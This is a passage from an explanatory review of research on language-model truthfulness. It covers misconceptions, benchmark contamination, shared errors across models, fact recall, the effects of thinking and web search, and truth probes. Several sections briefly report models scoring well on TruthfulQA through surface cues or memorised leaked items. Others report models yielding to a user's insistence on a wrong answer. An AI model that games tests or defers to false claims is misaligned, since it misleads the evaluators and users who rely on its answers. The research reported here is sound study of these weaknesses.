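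Lin and colleagues tested whether the odd style of the questions explained the result. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. Both results suggest that the models were repeating misconceptions, as we would expect if imitation works like a vote in which many voters share an error. A larger network has learned a superstition that a small one hasn't, and without suitable post-training, little in its training favors the less common correction.

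### Newer models and old misconceptions

The finding that larger models are less truthful no longer holds in general. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) reported in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models now often scored highest on TruthfulQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tested, was probably close to human performance on a new version of the test. Scores seemed to improve with size even among base models, but the researchers were unsure whether this would hold in a rigorous test of free-form answers.

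Post-training accounts for part of the improvement, since base models scored substantially below chat models of the same general ability. In terms of the vote, post-training gives more weight to sources that correct misconceptions. But base models also improved, and post-training can't explain that. Larger networks may be better at detecting from the form of a question that a careful answer should follow, or newer training sets may contain more corrections. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

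Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, tested four models on a different set of misconceptions. They asked the models whether each of fifty popular myths, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains, was true or false. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each endorsed 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 70B endorsed 22% and GPT-4o endorsed 24%. In the two sets of human results used for comparison, people endorsed 63% and 51%.

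The gap is large, but the test is flawed. The expected answer to every item was "false", so a model that answered "false" too readily would still score well. Some items are also arguable, such as the statement that psychiatric labels stigmatise people and cause harm.

The same models could still produce the myths. Koopman and Zuccon had a model write a passage supporting each myth, then put that passage in the prompt. Llama 3.3 then endorsed 65% of the myths, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%, though Llama 4 endorsed only 4%. With passages debunking the myths, three of the four models endorsed none. Adding "I truly believe" before the myth also tended to raise endorsement. These results fit a weighted vote, since the prompt changes which texts are relevant, but they fit equally well with a model that defers to whatever the user supplies.

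### What a TruthfulQA score means now

TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so its questions and answers may have entered the training text of later models, a problem called contamination. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites earlier evidence of this for TruthfulQA. Contamination of tests in general seems to be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported that some base models reproduced complete questions and reference answers from across 20 tests. Giving no credit for the leaked items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

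How much memorising inflates a score is harder to establish. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested six models on MMLU, another widely used public test. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when questions described their subjects indirectly instead of naming them. The fall could reflect lost familiarity, but indirect questions may also just be harder. When asked to restore a wrong option that had been hidden from each question, the models reproduced it word for word 14% of the time on average. The paper's headline figure is that models showed signs of memorisation on 72.5% of questions. This is less convincing because it also counts a model as having memorised a question if it can fill in one missing word, which a good reader can often do from context.

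Deleting the exact questions from the training text would not fully solve the problem. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, discussions and synthetic examples can still lead a model to the expected answer. With misconceptions, it is also hard to define cheating. An article explaining that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis contains an answer to a TruthfulQA question, but a model ought to learn the truth from such articles. Developers may also use similar questions in post-training, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. A high score can therefore show that a model handles famous misconceptions well without showing much about how it handles less famous ones.

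A model can also exploit the test without memorising its answers. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Many of the wrong options were paraphrases of one another, so the odd one out was often right. Evans and colleagues responded with the new version, which offers one right and one wrong answer. They doubted that models had been exploiting this pattern, because nearly all scored higher on the new version than on the old. This is weak evidence, since guessing gets half the questions right with two options and far fewer with five or six.

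The new version has a milder form of the same problem. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and how many negative words they contained. It picked out the right answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. Negation was the most useful feature, because the right answer to a question about a myth is often that something does not happen. Namjoo and colleagues have released a set of 476 pairs with most of this clue removed. *HalluLens* (2025) argues that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date.

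### Familiar names

A model can also favor a popular error over the truth even when few people have ever stated the error. The sentence "Sydney is Australia's largest city" is true and doesn't say that Sydney is the capital, but it strengthens the association between Sydney and Australia, which can interfere with a weak memory of Canberra.

*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) gives an example of a model relying on a name's usual association instead of the facts in its prompt. Llama 3 70B was told that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China, and was then asked who lives in Russia. It replied that Li Wei's name is Chinese and concluded that neither of them lives in Russia.

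*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes how common facts crowd out rarer ones that share much of their wording, and fits the resulting error rate with a logarithm:

error rate = α × log(P / P₀)

P is how many times more common the popular fact is than the rare one, P₀ is the point where errors begin, and α is a constant. Each doubling of P adds the same amount to the error rate, so an increase from 2 to 4 adds as much as an increase from 50 to 100. The paper fits a similar term for model size, which suggests that making a model larger does not by itself remove this kind of error.

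Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, tested whether models favor well-known names when asked who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born, all questions with settled answers. They counted a person or place as better known if more Wikipedia language editions had a page on it. About 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were better known than the right one, and 20% to 40% appeared alongside the subject of the question more often than the right answer did. A model might name a film's producer when asked for its director.

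These percentages make the pull look more general than it is. The medians for GPT-3.5's mistakes vary a good deal by subject:

| Question | Language editions for the right answer | Language editions for the wrong answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 21 | 5 |
| Performer of a song | 31.5 | 39 |
| Birthplace of a player | 75 | 186 |

The pull toward famous answers is clear for birthplaces, where the model kept naming a small set of famous cities and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. The pull is slight for songs. For films, the typical wrong director was *less* well known than the right one, so fame cannot explain most of those mistakes. Ni and colleagues found the strongest pull where the models had learned least, and there it may be simple guesswork. Big cities produce more basketball players than small towns do, so a person with no other information would also guess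 a big city.

### The same mistake in different models

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so different models can make the same errors. Asking several models and trusting the majority is therefore less reliable than it would be if their errors were independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Some overlap is expected because question writers make certain wrong options tempting, but more accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. One likely reason is that better models no longer make careless mistakes, so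 their remaining errors are ones that the available text encourages.

A majority vote among models can fail when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a user who doesn't know the law can't tell which model is right.

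Repeated answers from one model have the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed fifty answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Part of this agreement came from the position of the answer options. In a smaller comparison, Claude models shared some of the wrong answers more often than chance would explain, though this was clear only for the two less capable of the three models tested. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step cut its error rate on high-agreement questions from 39% to 28%, which gives some support to Evans's view that written reasoning improves the majority vote.

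Choosing a checker from a different company helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models will both accept the same false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this only to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving each model's error rate would reduce it to 4.2%.

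The two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured among 15 open models, one for pairs from the same family and the other for pairs from different families. They read each model's verdicts from its internal activity, using simple classifiers called probes. Mixing families reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe shared errors rose slightly. For larger groups, they cite an estimate that a panel of nine leading models provides about as much information as two independent votes.

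Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

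## Why does a model miss facts it has stored?

When a model gets a settled question wrong, it may never have stored the right answer, or it may have stored the answer and failed to recall it. Ordinary test scores don't distinguish between these failures. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test called WikiProfile to separate them. They concluded that the leading models of the time had stored almost every fact in the test, and that most of the models' errors were failures of recall.

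### Testing storage and recall separately

WikiProfile has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One of the paper's examples is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model has encoded a fact, the researchers give it the passage leading up to the fact, stopping just before "the Boardwalk" in this case, and ask it to continue. In a second version, a question replaces the unfinished sentence. The passages average 116 words. The model answers each version eight times without thinking, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the answers to *either* version are right.

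To test whether the model knows the fact, the researchers ask it four questions without the passage. Two follow the order of the article, such as "Where did Oasis play their first show?" Two reverse it, such as "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The fact counts as known only if the model answers each of the four correctly more than half the time. The other four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

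Thirteen models gave more than four million answers, with and without thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them, and on a sample of about 4,000, its grades agreed with GPT-5's 98.2% of the time. The table shows results for six of the models as shares of all the facts.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
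| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25–33% of them. Thinking let models trained to use it recall 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall without it.

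Calderon and colleagues also argue that making a model larger increases what it stores without necessarily improving its access to it. They cite the Gemma 3 models, where the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest to 23% in the largest, while the share encoded but never recalled rose from 13% to 32%. But the second share can rise because a model that has encoded more facts has more that it can fail to recall. Of the facts each model had encoded, the share recalled without thinking also rose, from about 6% in the smallest to about 47% in the largest.

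### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tests, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four knowledge tests. Suppose a model had an 80% chance of passing each test, with or without the passage, and each result was independent of the others. Then 96% of the facts would count as encoded and only 41% as known. That gap would be larger than any in the table, even though the model would do equally well with and without the passage.

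Results on different questions about the same fact are not independent, since a model that can say where Oasis first played will usually answer a rewording of the question too. If the results for each fact always agreed, the definitions would create no gap at all. GPT-5's figures give a rough idea of where real results fall between independence and full agreement. Of the facts it had encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9%, both reversed questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. Counting only the direct questions, it therefore failed on about 17% of the encoded facts, half the 35% that the full definition gives. The 17% is still substantial, and it is a better measure of what the model loses when the passage is removed, because the direct questions ask for the same answer as the encoding tests.

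The pass mark matters less than the number of questions. When the researchers raised the pass mark from 50% to 99%, which in practice means getting every answer right, the leading models still counted as having encoded nearly all the facts. Natural phrasings and phrasings close to the article had similar success rates, so wording doesn't explain much either.

Besides helping the model recall a fact, the passage may also contain clues that narrow down the answer. Another passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, formed in Glasgow in 1985, and lists three other members before the model has to name the bassist. The researchers limited this problem by choosing facts that were hard to guess from the passage. But a model could also have memorised the article's wording without storing the fact in a form it can use to answer other questions.

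The high encoding rates also apply to Wikipedia, which developers probably favour when they choose training text. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5, with thinking but without web access, correctly answered 55% of the questions in SimpleQA, a harder set of short factual questions. OpenAI did not test how many of the missed facts the model had encoded.

### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. The researchers infer that the model has stored most rare facts but has difficulty recalling them.

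Most of the errors on rare facts in this test come from recall, but rarity also affects storage, even though the model has encoded nearly all the facts tested. Rare facts were eleven times as likely as popular ones to be missing from storage, and 2.4 times as likely to be stored but not directly recalled. The encoding scores for rare and popular facts differ little because both are close to 100%.

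### Reversed questions

A model that has learned "A is B" often can't produce A when asked about B, a weakness called the reversal curse. GPT-5, for example, scored 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. In multiple choice, however, the reversed questions were easier than the direct ones for nine of the thirteen models and about as easy for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one.

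A simpler explanation is that multiple-choice options let the model use the fact in its original direction. A question about the Boardwalk includes Oasis among the options, so the model can start from "Oasis", recall where the band first played, and match that to the question. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) found that models could handle reversed facts when both names appeared in the prompt, and that they tended to recall information starting from the names in a question. The wording of a question may also rule out some options. One reversed question in WikiProfile asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and Friends Again is one of the four options.

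Training experiments give more support to the idea that the reverse link is missing. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods that reduce the reversal curse. The methods worked only when they explicitly trained the model to predict the name that the reversed question asks for, and the networks seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models trained on facts in both orders did almost equally well in both directions, and that models' difficulty with reversed questions did not come from failing to understand inverse relations. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50% by changing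 its training data.

WikiProfile can't settle the matter because both of its encoding tests run in the original direction. A model that fails on the Boardwalk question can name the Boardwalk when given Oasis, but nobody has tested whether it ever stored the link from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

### Recognising a fact before being able to state it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how models come to recognise answers they can't produce. They invented 150 facts on subjects such as medicine and politics, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained two models from each of four families on these sentences, one with three to four billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

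After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked the models to name the cure, to confirm the right cure and to reject a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in training. Models in every family learned to judge a proposed answer before they could produce the answer. The gap usually closed with more training, but never did for the smaller Phi-4 model. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

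These results suggest another explanation for WikiProfile's findings, which is that a model may have only weakly learned the facts it can complete from a passage but not from a bare question. If so, there is no sharp line between facts a model hasn't stored and facts it has stored but can't recall. Rare facts fit this explanation well, since models see them less often in training. If weak learning is the cause, more exposure during training could also fix some of what WikiProfile counts as failures of recall, whereas Calderon and colleagues expect future gains to come more from better use of what models already store.

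Leading models show a similar pattern on real events. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Judging is easier partly because a blind guess is right half the time. But a model that recognised half of the scores and guessed on the rest would average 75%, and GPT-5.4 averaged 84%. For older and less widely reported events, models more often recognised the right figure but couldn't supply it, or could do neither.

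Recognition also has a weakness when facts change. Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences to give a new answer and continued training. The models then produced the new answer, but when asked to judge each answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The new sentences didn't state that the old answer had become false, and real news often leaves this out too.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

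Thinking helps in mathematics because each step supplies something that the next one needs. It is less obvious why it would help with a question such as where Oasis first played, which has no such steps. Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to think, thinking made right answers more consistent across the eight tries, which is evidence against the idea that it helps by varying the answers until one happens to be right. Thinking also recovered 40–65% of the facts that these models had encoded but fewer than 20% of those they had not, which suggests that it mainly helps with recall. The Gemma 3 models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently, so the benefit may depend on training the model to think.

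In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is that thinking gives the network more computation, because each extra token requires another pass through all its layers. To test this, they replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Simple questions from SimpleQA-Verified | Template questions from EntityQuestions |
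|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Real thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Repeating the meaningless filler "Let me think." produced most of the improvement when the model had one try at each question. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so length mattered, though on SimpleQA-Verified the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens. When the model had up to 100 tries at each question, no amount of filler matched real thinking.

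The other explanation is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the right one. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, the model wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts from its thinking, removed the one that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. The model answered correctly, but when filler of the same length replaced the facts, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, recalled facts helped more than filler of similar length.

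### When thinking adds errors

Since the model supplies these prompting facts itself, they may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-equipped model to check them. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41% of answers were right when all the checked facts in the thinking were true, and 26% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71% and 32%. Much of this gap comes from question difficulty, since a model that knows little about a subject tends to get both the facts and the answer wrong. The gap was smaller but still present when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

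Thinking can also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models' answers to trivia questions with and without thinking. For the 8B model, thinking turned a wrong answer into a right one on 11.7% of questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 7.5%. The net gain was about four points, but the model lost one in seven of the answers it had got right without thinking. The 32B model lost one in ten. Some answers might have changed between any two tries, so thinking may not be responsible for every loss. In the cases that went wrong, however, the thinking often contained remarks such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure", even though producing more text gives the model no new evidence about a fact it only half remembers.

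The WikiProfile figures don't include these losses. A fact counts as recalled if the model gets it right either with or without thinking, so the figures slightly overstate how well a model recalls facts with thinking switched on.

More thinking doesn't always help. Davidson and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 did not meaningfully change how often they gave the right share price, basketball score or lottery number. This doesn't contradict WikiProfile, which tested turning thinking on rather than increasing it. The kind of fact may also matter. Listing nine kings can help a model recall the tenth, but it is hard to see what related facts would help it recall the score of a particular game.

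### What web search fixes

With web search, a model can read an answer instead of recalling it. When GPT-5's thinking model wrote biographies of notable people, the share of false claims was 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it, according to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card.

The gain from search is much larger for facts that changed after training, which a model cannot recall. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) collected 225 of these, such as football transfers and new chief executives. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its series, answered 23% of open questions correctly. With its usual search tool, it was right on 93.5% of the questions it answered. When Luna and six open-weight configurations judged whether a claim was still accurate, search improved their scores by 27 to 42 points.

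Search can raise or lower a model's accuracy, depending on the search tool. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search, 70.1% with OpenAI's own search, and 41.0% and 36.1% with two other search tools.

### New errors from search

A model with search can give an outdated answer and cite a source for it. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1, but Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and said yes, citing PayPal's website.

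In 54% of its searches with its usual tool, Luna opened no page and relied on the short extracts in the search results. In tests where all the models had the same search results, answers based only on extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Citations that contradicted the answer were also more common, at 6.4% compared with 2.3%.

A further test suggests that reading the page helps, although models might also open fewer pages on questions that are harder for other reasons. Gemma 4 31B endorsed an outdated claim about a sports player in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the right page among the results, but in none when the page was already in its prompt. The smaller Qwen3 8B improved less, from 16 errors in 49 cases to eight. In its remaining errors, the player's new club scored higher than the old one in the network's upper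 layers, but the old club scored higher at the end, so a model can still give its stored answer after taking in the new one.

A model's own earlier mistake can have the same effect. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) took questions that four models had answered wrongly. They put each model's wrong answer back into the conversation as its own earlier reply, then supplied passages containing the right answer. A confident earlier answer lowered the accuracy of one model, Nemotron, by 16 points compared with the passages alone. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 33 points and gpt-oss-120b's by 13.

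Better search results don't necessarily correct such mistakes. When Pagadala and colleagues placed the right page at the top of the search results, the models often didn't open it. Returning twenty results per search instead of five found more of the right pages but barely changed accuracy. But putting the decisive passage in the prompt raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron compared with an uninformative passage. Even with the decisive passage, Nemotron used up its searches without answering in 19 of 51 attempts. These tests used about 25 difficult questions that the models had already got wrong, so failure rates in everyday use are probably lower.

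Search can also make a model more likely to answer a question that has no answer, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of the fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which fell from 61% to 28%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average. The models did worst on underspecified questions, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state. With search, they declined to answer only 22% of these.

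## Does a model represent truth separately from likelihood?

A language model represents truth separately from likelihood to some extent. Its internal activity often differs between simple true statements and false ones, even when the false ones are more probable as text. But this difference depends on what the model has stored, so a mistake based on a strong association can produce almost the same activity as a fact.

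Most of the evidence comes from probes that read this internal activity.

### How a truth probe works

Researchers give a model statements that they have labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". For each statement they record the model's vector at one layer, usually at the full stop, where attention can gather information from the whole sentence. They then fit one weight for each number in the vector. In the version from *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), the probe calculates:

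probability that the statement is true = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the statement's vector, μ is the average vector of the training statements, and w is the list of weights. The dot stands for the same multiply-and-add step that produces a token's score. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training changes only w, not the language model. Researchers call w a truth direction because it points in one direction in the space of possible vectors.

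Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the statements well but scores false ones above true ones.

A high probe score shows that a single weighted sum of the vector's entries can extract something that correlates with truth in the test statements. That information may not be about truth. If all the true statements in a set are also the more familiar ones, a probe for familiarity will score just as well. A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers.

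### The first results

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 statements covering six subjects, including animals, chemical elements and inventions. Probes trained on five of the subjects did well on the sixth, as one would expect if the model represented truth the same way across subjects.

Burns and colleagues found a way to train a probe without labels. Their method takes pairs of opposite statements and looks for a direction that makes this quantity small:

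loss = (1 − p(statement) − p(opposite))² + (the smaller of the two probabilities)²

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to one, and the second keeps it from outputting 0.5 every time. The probe's accuracy was often above 80%, and slightly higher than the accuracy of the models' own answers.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simpler statements and a simpler probe, whose direction is the average vector of the true statements minus the average vector of the false ones. In the LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. The wording of the statements can't explain this accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the words scored 0.49 on the same transfer, while the published probes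 scored 0.97.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the direction affects the model's output. They added it to the vectors of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and had the model label each statement. One direction moved the 13-billion-parameter model 85% of the way from its usual response to a false statement to its usual response to a true one, and 97% of the way in reverse. However, a direction fitted to separate probable from improbable text, with no facts involved, still moved it 70% and 54% of the way, respectively. Truth and probability almost coincide in the Spanish statements used in this test, so the test does little to distinguish the two.

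### Likely text and the word "not"

To find out what a probe has learned, researchers need statements on which truth and its rivals disagree.

| What the probe might detect | A false statement that it would accept |
|---|---|
| Probable text | "The city of Paris is not in France" |
| Common belief | "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" |
| Strong association | "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" |
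| What a certain speaker would say | "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" (for Charles Darwin) |

True statements that people rarely write, such as one naming the club where Oasis first played, test the same rivals from the other side.

Of the other properties a truth probe might be detecting, likelihood is the easiest to test, because the likely ending of a negated statement is often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. In Marks and Tegmark's datasets, truth and log probability had a correlation of −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about translations. A probe that detected only likelihood would therefore do worse than chance on these statements, as probes trained on likely and unlikely text did. Truth probes often did well,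 especially when their training data included negations.

Truth probes can fail badly on negated statements, as the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2023. They trained probes like Azaria and Mitchell's on LLaMA 30B and tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance. The probes still performed poorly when the training data included 550 negated statements about companies. Burns's method was between 50% and 57% accurate on Levinstein and Herrmann's statements, even though its loss was close to zero. Some of the probes trained with his method had simply learned to tell which sentence in each pair contained the negation.

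Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in 2024, which *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) takes as its starting point. In their account, truth occupies two directions:

vector = average for the topic + t × (G + s × P)

The number t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction, and P is a direction whose meaning flips when the sentence contains "not". Making an affirmative statement true moves its vector along G + P, while making a negated statement true moves it along G − P. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly G + P, so its success on negated ones depends on this product:

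(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

If P is longer than G, the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If P and G are equally long, it performs at chance on negated statements, and if G is longer, it classifies them correctly.

Poulis and colleagues found all three cases in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the P direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the G direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger's team had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers G explained more than P. Accordingly, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones between layers 4 and 10, but generalised well from the middle layers onward.

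This accounts for some of the early failures, though probably not all of them, since Levinstein and Herrmann had read the late layers. The age of their model may also have mattered, as may their larger probes, which had more freedom to fit quirks of the training data. Model size also matters. In *How High Is 0.6?*, probes trained on "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y" scored 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the 70-billion one, so the smaller model's probe was almost always wrong and the larger model's was barely better than a guess. Poulis and colleagues also found that truth probes became unreliable when checking a statement required counting or several steps of arithmetic.

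A probe that generalises widely probably detects more than likelihood. *How well do truth probes generalise* trained about 1,500 probes on Llama 2 13B and tested each on 18 datasets. To check whether the probes detected something beyond likelihood, it used TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers are meant to sound likely. Of the probes that generalised well, 94.6% passed this check.

### Common belief and strong associations

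Common belief is much harder to rule out. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial facts and acknowledged that their probes might be detecting what people commonly believe. In the discussion of the 18-dataset experiment, one of them agreed that negated statements can separate truth from likely text but not from what people think. Neither participant in that discussion was confident that TruthfulQA could separate truth from common belief.

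Levinstein and Herrmann argued that probing methods have an inherent difficulty separating truth from common belief. A supervised probe needs labels, and people can label only statements they already know to be true or false. On such statements, "true" and "true and commonly believed" give nearly the same labels. Burns's method needs no labels, but its consistency test, which checks that the probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one, can't separate the two either. If a statement has a 0.7 probability of being both true and commonly believed, it has a 0.3 probability of being false or not commonly believed. These also add up to one, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" would pass the test.

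Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) test the rival explanation, based on association, most directly in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They sorted the factual errors of LLaMA 3 8B and a Mistral model by cause. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. If it changed more than the average for right answers, they attributed the error to an association with the subject. Their example is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", since Obama's name and Chicago often occur together. Giving "Portland" as the birthplace of an obscure person is an error without such an association.

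| AUROC for telling errors from right answers (LLaMA 3 8B) | Errors without an association | Errors from an association |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The probe was good at detecting guesses but poor at detecting false associations. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activity mainly reflects whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Their sorting method guarantees some of the similarity between facts and associated errors, because it selects errors that depend on the subject's name. But interventions on other parts of the network gave the same result. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, rising from 1% of answers about the least popular third of subjects to 14% for the most popular.

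The 0.69 may be low partly because the model never stored the right answer to some of these questions, so a probe couldn't find it. A probe could then accurately reflect what the model has learned and still accept a falsehood that the model learned thoroughly. Even then, the associated errors are the ones a user would most want a probe to catch.

### What would Darwin say?

A model might also track what the current speaker would say. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this by having models play historical characters. It compared false statements that a character would have accepted, such as one about the aether, with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. If a probe measured what the speaker would say, role-play should shift its scores for the first group towards "true".

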